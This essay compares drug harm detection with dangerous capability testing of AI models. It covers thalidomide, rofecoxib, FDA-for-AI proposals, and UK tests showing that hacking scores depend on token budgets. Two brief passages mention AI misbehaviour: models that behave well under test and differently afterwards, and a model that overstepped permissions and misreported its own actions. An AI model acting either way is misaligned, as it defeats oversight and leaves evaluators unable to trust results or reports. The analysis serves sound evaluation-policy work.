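# Limits of the drug-harms analogy for dangerous capability testing of AI models

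## How drug harms are detected and how AI models are tested for danger

Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model has abilities that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers and governments mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and usually do so before release. Many people who want this testing to be compulsory cite drug regulation as a precedent. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Proposals for a similar system for AI models are usually called "an FDA for AI".

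Drug trials test whether a drug works and whether it harms the people who take it. Testing for harm seems the natural counterpart to dangerous capability testing, since both check what damage a new product might do before it is released to the public. But drug trials and capability tests produce different kinds of evidence, and much of the argument over an FDA for AI depends on this difference.

### How a drug is tested

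*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the usual steps in drug approval. The company tests its molecule on animals. In Phase I trials, it gives the drug to people without the disease to look for basic toxicity. Phase II and Phase III trials test safety and efficacy in patients. The company then compiles the results and manufacturing data into a massive dossier, which the regulator uses to decide whether the company may market the drug.

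During a trial, doctors record adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence in a person taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it, so even a leg broken on a skiing trip counts. Patients fall ill for many reasons, so a raw count is weak evidence about the drug. Researchers also need the background rate, which is how often a harm would occur without the drug. They get it from a control group of patients, whom they give a placebo or an older treatment and follow in the same way. If researchers assign patients to the groups at random, the groups should differ only in the drug. If 30 of 1,500 patients on the drug have heart attacks, against 15 of 1,500 in the control group, the drug is the likely cause of the extra 15.

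Some harms are too rare to turn up in a trial at all. By the rule of three, if none of n patients suffers a given harm, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the harm affects each patient independently with probability p, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, at least one case would appear more than 95% of the time.

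For a trial of 3,000 patients, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A drug that kills one patient in 2,000 would cause no deaths in such a trial about 22% of the time, and a drug that kills one in 10,000 would cause none about 74% of the time. If ten million people then took the second drug, about a thousand would die of it. The limit is looser for subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 patients are over 75, a clean result for them rules out only rates above one in 100.

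*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used the rule of three together with a control group. The planned sample was 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver events below 2.4 per 1,000 if none were seen. But 16 liver events were expected in this population anyway, so the study added a control cohort of similar size to check any signal above the limit.

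The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool safety data, advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. A trial that followed three thousand patients but never asked about their mood provides no evidence about whether the drug causes depression.

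Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of drugs for harm after approval. It relies on spontaneous reports, which are unprompted reports of suspected harm from doctors, patients or companies. These reports can reveal harms far too rare to show up in a trial, but they cannot show how common those harms are, because many cases go unreported and the number of people taking the drug may be uncertain. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance therefore advises companies not to calculate frequencies from reporting rates and to use the rule of three instead. As a result, a harm that nobody saw in the trials can be given an official frequency higher than its real one.

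Regulators can also order further trials after approval, change the label or take the drug off the market, but by then they have less leverage over the company. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

Drug harms are observed in patients, whereas dangerous capability tests look for abilities that could lead to harm but may never do so. Testers give the model a task that stands in for part of a real crime or accident, such as breaking into a practice network with planted weaknesses or answering questions that require a virologist's training. Some tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Testers also do red-teaming, in which people attack the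 model by every means they can think of to find flaws and harmful outputs.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, by May 2026 CAISI had done 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, called this chronic underfunding.

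Testers distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when someone deliberately tries to get it to, from propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A model may be able to write working attack code but almost never do so for an ordinary customer, while a fairly weak model may habitually delete files without being asked. The two can also change in different directions. The Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (凤凰网, October 2026) described how OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and kept within its permissions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at sustained work on hard tasks but still had weaknesses in respecting permissions and reporting its own actions.

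A model's propensity to cause harm is more like an adverse drug event than its capability to do so. Testers can sample 3,000 ordinary sessions, count the ones in which the model oversteps, and apply the rule of three if they find none. The resulting estimate is valid only if the sessions resemble real use and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Carpenter and Ezell point to research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Pharmacology has no real counterpart to this problem, because the liver's response to a drug does not depend on whether the patient is in a trial.

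Capability tests differ from drug trials because their results depend on elicitation, the tester's work to bring out the most a model can do with better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. One important setting is the token budget, the amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model may read and write while attempting a task. The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds at a break-in once in every 50 attempts on average, a tester who tries once will report failure 98% of the time, while one who tries 200 times will see at least one success about 98% of the time. A drug trial that finds no cases of a harm puts an upper limit on how often that harm occurs, but a failed capability test shows only that this tester did not get the model to succeed with the tools and effort used. The test result is therefore a lower limit on the model's ability, and a determined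 attacker may find more.

### The case for treating models like drugs

None of this weakens the best argument for the analogy, which is that drug and AI companies test their own products. A company that has invested heavily in a drug or a model runs the safety tests on it, benefits if they find nothing, and has a large say in what the public hears. It is also easy to run a test that finds nothing. A drug company can enrol a few hundred healthy people and stop early, and an AI company can prompt its model a handful of times, without tools, and report that it failed to show a dangerous capability. Readers of the published summary would struggle to tell a careful negative result from a careless one.

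For drugs, the law changed those incentives. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually sets a higher bar than a firm would set for itself, so firms test more and follow the regulator's prescribed methods more closely. Firms also earn more from their newest products than from old ones, and the same regulator must approve each new product, so even a rich company has reason to stay on good terms with it. AI developers depend on income from new models too, so a regulator with a veto would presumably have similar influence over them.

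Regulation can also produce knowledge. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The alternative is to trust companies to keep their word, which some advocates say has a poor record. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* bases part of its case on voluntary commitments that AI companies had already broken.

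### From Gary Marcus to Geoffrey Hinton

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016, before the current models existed. The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Asked for details of the agency he wanted, he called for an FDA-like safety review "prior to widespread deployment" (Fox News, *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*, 2023). A month later, his written *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) proposed something like clinical trials for large-scale deployments. The company would submit a safety case, and outside experts would evaluate the system and could demand more data. Small research deployments would need little more than registration.

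Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made much the same request as Marcus at that hearing. He asked for an agency to license the most capable systems, dangerous capability evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* drew lessons from the FDA for foundation models, the large general models that others build products on. By July 2024 the mood had changed, and the AI Now Institute thought premarket enforcement of any kind was a distant prospect.

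Concern about hacking revived the idea of testing AI models like drugs before release. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old vulnerabilities in widely used software. The next month Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was studying an executive order under which such models would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". But no drug trial proves that a drug is completely safe. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none die, the trial shows only that the death rate is probably below one in 1,000. The FDA also approves drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits justify them.

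The order that followed was much weaker than Hassett's remark had suggested. Trump put off a signing planned for 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped them. The government's review window also shrank from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

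The executive order Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that section of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order and said he would go further, with a bill to make reviews compulsory. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators had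 a draft that would create a duty of care for AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, argued on a podcast that aired on 6 October 2026 that a company cannot sell a new drug without first convincing the FDA, which costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as demanding a requirement. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a closed briefing for senators that he had recently attended persuaded him that the burden of proof should fall on developers. He said his guess was that things would be much worse within a year or two.

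### What an approval system depends on

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell give the most careful account of what these proposals would need. They take no position on whether approval is the best form of regulation, even for drugs. They define approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator makes a firm test its product before taking some further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The June 2026 order meets neither condition, because a developer can decline the test and the order gives no agency the power to stop a release.

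An approval regime needs an identifiable product. For drugs, that product is the molecule, and a regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same one. Frontier AI has no agreed measure of which models are risky enough to need approval, and companies and users keep modifying models after release, so it is unclear when a model becomes a new product. A failed drug that never reaches the market does little harm, but somebody can steal an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility that approval might have to begin before a large training run.

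The regulator must also know which firms to watch. The sponsors of new medicines are well known because drug development is expensive and patents force companies to identify themselves. The main AI developers are also well known, for now. But the firms that deploy a model are often not the one that built it, and they usually lack the expertise and inside information to test it properly. This problem is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run without the developer knowing. Rising training costs could keep the number of developers small, though better algorithms could increase it.

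Carpenter and Ezell see the harms themselves as perhaps the analogy's worst fit. Many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades. They can define it, measure it and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death, and trials are large enough for ordinary statistics to work. With frontier AI, people can name some harms but not put a probability on them, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Red-teaming does not solve this, because it is biased towards dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The objection seems weaker for hacking than for most other dangers, since break-ins are familiar and have a long record, and it is strongest for catastrophes that have never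 occurred.

Approval also requires that the regulator can observe testing and development. A drug under study in the United States must be registered with the FDA, and its trials take place in clinics and hospitals, with outside scientists and statisticians involved. An AI company can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone, and may not keep detailed records. Close supervision can also require a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of US government bank examiners at over 60,000 in 2022, roughly two thousand for every CAISI employee.

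Finally, the rules must be enforceable. Doctors and insurers help the agency enforce drug law, because doctors mostly will not prescribe an unapproved medicine and insurers will not pay for it. Similar institutions for AI are at an early stage. A laboratory abroad can build a model under looser rules, and the model's effects may spread across borders in a way that a bad pill's do not, so international agreement matters more for AI than it has for drugs. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power in large data centers, which governments or computing providers could monitor to help enforce the rules.

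Carpenter and Ezell stress that these points describe the present and could change. The FDA also started without a veto. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them only once they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, and both depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics made alongside the changes in law. Regulators could learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as registration, reporting requirements and incident reporting systems, before they are given a veto. Some of this has begun since 2024. CAISI's evaluations are this kind of practice, and the "covered frontier model" threshold is an attempt to define the regulated product by what it can do.

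Crises helped drive those changes in drug law, but a regulator that learns from crises needs the public to survive them in good shape. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe AI risks, if they materialize, may create conditions that are hard to escape.

### Base models, applications and the price of waiting

The AI Now Institute calls an FDA for AI a blunt metaphor. After convening experts on the agency, it concluded that the FDA's approach carries over best to applications, meaning products with a particular use. A tool that reads chest scans has a purpose, a set of intended patients and a right answer to compare against, so testers can check whether it is safe and effective. A base model, the general system on which applications are built, has none of these, and the institute doubts that testing could identify all its possible harms in advance. For base models, it suggests borrowing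 from the way financial regulation handles risks to the whole financial system, and it asks at minimum for clear documentation of the model and its training data.

AI Now's argument is persuasive about ordinary harms, such as a faulty diagnosis or a biased hiring tool, but much less so about dangerous capabilities. If a model can break into networks, that ability belongs to the base model, and a person who exploits it will not submit their application for approval. Testing base models for a few grave abilities is also a smaller task than listing everything that could go wrong with them. The argument is therefore a strong objection to certifying base models as generally safe, but only a weak one to testing them for hacking ability.

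AI Now does agree with other supporters of the FDA model that a regulator has most power before a product reaches the market, because the company wants its approval. Opponents object that waiting for approval delays the product's benefits. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in reply to Hassett, uses beta blockers as an example. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The piece cites estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials take the blame when an approved drug kills someone but hear little about the patients who die waiting, so they err towards caution. The piece adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months.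 It also argues that large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than start-ups can, and that requiring approval for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

The comparison of years with months is the weakest part of this argument. A drug takes a long time mostly because patients in its trials have to enrol, take the medicine and be followed to see whether they fall ill. A capability test can finish in days or weeks, and the longest review the White House is known to have considered was 90 days. A 90-day delay still matters when a model might help defenders find flaws in their own software, and careful elicitation would tend to lengthen the wait. The point about blame is harder to answer. The FDA sees evidence of a drug's benefits and harms in the same dossier, and Marcus wanted an AI regulator to balance the two as the FDA does. A dangerous capability test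 produces no evidence of benefit, so an agency that decided on its results alone would have even less reason than the FDA to consider the harm a delay does.

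## Thalidomide and rofecoxib: harms that appeared in patients

A harmful drug makes people ill without anyone intending it, but regulators cannot always identify the harm by waiting and counting cases. Thalidomide caused a birth defect so rare and distinctive that a few doctors could trace it to the drug. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, which many people of its users' age have anyway, so it took randomized trials to establish that the drug was a cause.

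### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug, thalidomide went on sale in 46 countries, and its sellers advertised it as completely safe until November 1961.

Thalidomide began causing harm before it was on the market. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* identifies the first known case as a girl born without ears in Germany in 1956. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had given his pregnant wife free samples. Doctors did not publicly link such defects to thalidomide until five years later. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports that about 10,000 affected children had been born by the time the drug was withdrawn in 1961 and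 1962.

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, was one of the doctors who linked thalidomide to birth defects. In May 1961 he delivered two babies, three weeks apart, who had almost the same malformations and died within days. According to EDSITEment, an American educational website, he had seen nothing so severe in seven years of deliveries. The ward nurses were also growing suspicious, because miscarriages had surged since the start of the year, many of the fetuses were malformed, and all the women were McBride's patients. The nurses were unintentionally comparing his patients with those of other doctors.

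McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that December, reporting that one in five women who had taken the drug in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child, according to the summary in Vandenbroucke (2003), *Thalidomide*. In Hamburg, the children's doctor Widukind Lenz started from the affected children and found that 41 of 46 mothers had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. That figure would prove little if nearly every pregnant woman in Hamburg took the drug, but the geographic pattern of cases also implicated it. An account from Sydney University Press notes that West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany none, while Canada had over 150 and the United States, where the FDA had not approved the drug, almost none.

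A few cases were enough because the background rate was so low. Suppose a malformation occurs in one birth in 10,000 without the drug. A doctor who delivers 20 babies exposed to a harmless drug has about one chance in 500,000 of seeing two or more cases. If the drug causes the malformation one time in five, the same doctor should expect four. Many doctors watching many drugs will see some coincidences, but very few as unlikely as two cases in 20 births with a harmless drug.

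Thalidomide also damaged nerves. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the *British Medical Journal* in which Leslie Florence reported on patients who had taken the drug for eight months to two years. They had tingling feet and hands, night cramps and sometimes an unsteady walk, and the symptoms eased when they stopped the tablets. Stopping a drug is a simple test of whether it caused a harm, but it works only for harms that can wear off, so it cannot be used for birth defects or heart attacks.

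### VIGOR: a trial about stomachs

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, and blocking COX-1 was thought to cause the drugs' well-known side effects of ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2. The FDA approved it in 1999, but Merck still had to show that it harmed the stomach less than the older drugs did.

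The VIGOR trial tested whether rofecoxib caused less upper gastrointestinal harm than naproxen. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported the results in November 2000 in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. Researchers at 301 sites in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and randomly assigned 4,047 to rofecoxib and 4,029 to naproxen. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use. Researchers followed half the patients for nine months or more. On gastrointestinal harm, the trial was a success for Merck. 56 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed ulcer, bleed or similar event, compared with 121 on naproxen.

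But patients on rofecoxib also had more heart attacks than those on naproxen. The article gave only percentages, 0.4% against 0.1%, and presented the difference as a lower rate with naproxen. Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by three editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave the counts. The data behind the article included 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The article had left out three more, all on rofecoxib, which brought the totals to 20 and 4.

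Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The two groups had spent almost exactly the same total time in the trial, so if the drugs were equally risky, each of the 24 heart attacks was equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of 20 or more falling in the rofecoxib group would then be about one in 1,300, the same as the chance of at least 20 heads in 24 coin tosses. However, a trial that records every kind of illness is more likely to show a large gap in at least one of them by chance, and Bombardier and colleagues had not planned a separate analysis of heart events. They were collecting these events for a later pooled study, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot and rofecoxib does not.

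That difference between the drugs also meant that naproxen might have been preventing heart attacks, rather than rofecoxib causing them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which was happening. A control group provides a background rate only if researchers know what the control treatment does. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks, an unlikely effect for a painkiller.

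The three missing cases are a separate problem. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, reported Merck's defence that they fell after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Curfman and colleagues answered that at least two of the article's authors had known about the cases four and a half months before publication, in time to include them. The editors first learned of them in 2001, when the FDA made updated data public. Because the FDA held the data, it could expose an omission that readers of the article could not have spotted.

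### APPROVe: a trial about bowel polyps

After VIGOR, nobody began a randomized trial designed mainly to measure heart risk. The companies instead tested their drugs for new uses and monitored patients' hearts during those tests. Sales of rofecoxib and similar drugs passed $5 billion a year. Drazen (2005), in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, argues that a trial focused on heart risk, started in 1999 and run with urgency, could have prevented substantial illness and perhaps many deaths.

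The answer on rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk came from APPROVe, a trial Merck funded to find out whether three years of the drug would stop bowel polyps from coming back. Researchers randomly assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to an identical-looking placebo (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*). Doctors saw the patients at set intervals and recorded every serious illness. An outside committee that did not know which patients were taking rofecoxib then decided which suspected cardiovascular events were real.

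The committee confirmed heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient followed for one year. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.11. There were 21 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group. Because the control was a placebo, the higher rate of clotting events on rofecoxib could not be explained by the control treatment protecting the heart.

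On 30 September 2004 the researchers stopped APPROVe, about two months before its planned end, on the advice of its outside safety board and its steering committee. Merck took rofecoxib off the market the same day.

The length of follow-up mattered as much as the number of patients. In the first 18 months, 22 patients on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo had a confirmed event. After that, 24 on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo did. If the trial had ended at 18 months, its results would have looked reassuring. An earlier analysis had pooled more than 28,000 patients from 23 trials and found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo, but those patients contributed only a little over 14,000 patient-years, or about six months each on average.

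The 18-month threshold is less certain than it looks. Bresalier and colleagues chose to split the data there only after seeing the results, and the early figures were still compatible with a doubling of the risk. The groups' rates of heart failure and related conditions, which the committee did not check, had begun to diverge after about five months.

The discovery came from planned monitoring rather than luck. APPROVe was about polyps, but Merck had set up a standard procedure in 1998 for checking heart events in its rofecoxib trials, and the monitoring in APPROVe was part of a planned safety assessment. The trial could answer a question other than its main one because the researchers followed everybody, recorded illnesses of all kinds and had a comparison group. There were 46 clotting events among the 1,287 people taking rofecoxib, whose average age was 59, and that number would not have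 alarmed anyone if the comparison group had not had only 26.

### Why doctors' reports came late

An ordinary doctor had no such comparison. At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 100 similar patients on rofecoxib would expect about 0.7 heart attacks in a year, against 0.3 if none of them took it. That doctor would have an even chance of seeing no heart attacks that year. If a patient did have one, the doctor could not tell from the heart attack itself whether the drug was responsible. Drazen points out that spontaneous reports are therefore poor at revealing a rise in common conditions, which do more damage to public health, though they are good at revealing a rise in rare ones such as sudden liver failure.

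Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, compared the dates of heart attacks with the dates they were reported. Of 2,422 reports in the World Health Organization's database that named rofecoxib as a suspected cause, 93% described a heart attack that happened before the drug's withdrawal but was reported afterwards. Statistical screening of the database flagged the drug only in the last quarter of 2004, when it was already off the market. The researchers suspect that publicity, and perhaps lawyers, prompted people to look back and report. The study may understate how much was reported before the withdrawal, because its listed search terms do not include "myocardial infarction" on its own, the usual medical name for a heart attack. Still, most of these heart attacks happened before the withdrawal,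 and nobody had attributed them to the drug by then.

The same team found a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks in European health records from the third quarter of 2000. These records include prescriptions, and doctors record heart attacks in them whether or not they suspect a drug. But the method did not correct for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who did not, and getting access to the records could have added a delay of six months to a year.

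Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, repeated the exercise with British records. One of their methods compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. This method gave a signal within two years of the British launch. A more conventional comparison between patients who had these events and patients who did not took three years. The first method overstates the risk when use of a drug is growing, as it normally is just after a launch, so two years is probably an underestimate. Both teams also already knew about rofecoxib's harms when they chose which drug and which harm to study.

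Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that rofecoxib could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. They applied the excess in the APPROVe trial, 16 events per 1,000 patients, to the more than 80 million people who took the drug. The estimate is probably too high, because many people took the drug for far less time than the trial patients did. Even a tenth of it, 130,000 events, would be a very large number for doctors to miss.

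### Most known reactions go unreported

Doctors often fail to report a reaction even when they could recognize it. The best overall estimate comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those reported to an official system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

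These percentages cover only reactions that somebody had identified. A heart attack that no doctor connects with a painkiller may never enter the calculation, so the share of all drug harm that goes unreported could be even higher.

Even a distinctive illness may go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare, life-threatening reaction, usually to a drug, in which the skin blisters and peels away. Doctors could hardly overlook it, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national monitoring programme. For thalidomide, it helped that McBride and Lenz both chose to publish.

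### Harms that need someone to attempt them

Drug harms occur whether or not anyone looks for them, but they can go unnoticed. Someone has to suspect the drug or compare its users with other people, and then tell others. Better comparisons make detection less dependent on alert doctors.

Researchers can make that comparison because a drug's harm usually falls on the person who takes it and doesn't depend on anyone's intent. Rofecoxib affected the hearts and blood vessels of patients who took it as directed, so researchers who knew who was taking the drug knew whose health to follow. Thalidomide is a partial exception because the worst injuries were to the children of women who took it, but a doctor could still find the mother and ask what she had taken.

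A dangerous AI capability may produce no events until someone tries to use it. In an AI version of VIGOR, researchers might give 4,000 office workers a model that can break into computer networks, give another 4,000 an older model that cannot, and follow both groups for nine months. If none of the workers wanted to break into anything, there would be no break-ins in either group. By the rule of three, the researchers could conclude that fewer than one in 1,300 such workers would use the new model for a break-in over nine months. That conclusion would be sound for office workers, but the researchers would have learned almost nothing about what a criminal could do with the model.

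Longer and larger studies, which worked for rofecoxib, would not help much with an AI model that can break into networks. Following the workers using the model for three years instead of nine months would give a slow harm time to appear, but the model has this ability from the first day. A larger group would help only if it happened to include an attacker. Even then, the victim would probably be someone outside the study, who might never learn that a model was involved.

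Harmful propensities, such as deleting files unasked, follow the drug pattern, and researchers could compare a model's users with a control group, much as the APPROVe trial did with rofecoxib. User reports would have the same problem as reports of drug harms, because people lose files for many other reasons. But someone has to make a model try to break into a network to find out whether it can.

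## UK tests of AI hacking ability: results that depend on the tester's effort

Two testers can give the same model the same hacking task and get opposite results because one let the model work longer. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this effect and found that on its hardest hacking tasks, a model appeared capable only if the test ran long enough.

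### Longer tests of the same models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Five covered software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, and two covered hacking. Only two models were tested on all seven. Each model attempted each of its tasks at least five separate times.

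One hacking benchmark had 71 self-contained exercises that required the model to exploit a weakness in a program or website and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a small company's network. The model started with a foothold in the network and had to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines, to copy data out of a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

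A model attacks such a network by writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command. Each step uses up part of its token budget. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the test software replaced the older parts with a summary so that the run could continue. The researchers allowed up to 50 million tokens for each of the 71 exercises and up to 100 million for the network attack. When AISI tracks progress from one model to the next, it allows only 2.5 million per exercise.

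According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the work, models solved about 8% of the hacking exercises only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network exercise. In AISI's tests, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps across all ten. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the improvement, but the later version also completed a second network exercise that no earlier model had completed.

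AISI also estimates the length of task that each model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The 14-hour figure is shaky. The longest exercise in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. Without a tight cap, newer models solve so many of the exercises that AISI could not calculate a task length for them, which is one reason it kept the 2.5 million limit. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more believable because both figures fall within the range of the exercises.

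A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A cap also hides more of what newer models can do, because they generally make better use of extra tokens. When AISI measured the past year's progress in hacking with 50 million tokens per exercise instead of 2.5 million, the trend was about 60% steeper.

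### Medical questions as a counterexample

Extra tokens did not help on every benchmark. HealthBench is a set of medical questions with marking schemes written by doctors, and testers usually allow about 16,000 tokens for each answer. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit to 10 million, scores rose by only about 0.3 points on average. All six models they tested had levelled off within the usual budget. In mathematics, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, but their usual budgets were already several million tokens.

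AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A model that writes attack code can run it, see that it fails and try something else, but it gets no such feedback when answering a medical question. This seems plausible, though McFadyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the marking or the software around the model may have held down the HealthBench scores.

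Even HealthBench scores depended on the test method. The models did better when they could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best one. Splitting the 10 million tokens among ten separate runs, and again counting the best, raised the average success rate from about 50% to 78%. Some models gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient would not know which answer was best and could not get the full benefit of several attempts, so the lower score may be closer to ordinary use of a medical assistant. An attacker can benefit more from repeated attempts, because a successful break-in is usually obvious.

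### Why a rising curve gives a lower limit

A model's score is the share of its runs that succeed within the token budget. A run that would succeed after 40 million tokens counts as a failure if the tester stops it at 10 million. Raising the budget can turn failures into successes but cannot undo a success, so the score at one budget is a lower limit on the score at any larger budget.

If the curve is still rising when the test ends, a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelling off if the score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models that took the 71 hacking exercises were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

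In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. An official who saw only the 5% figure might think the model was well short of a danger threshold that it had already crossed. AISI cautioned that it had made enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate the true success rates precisely.

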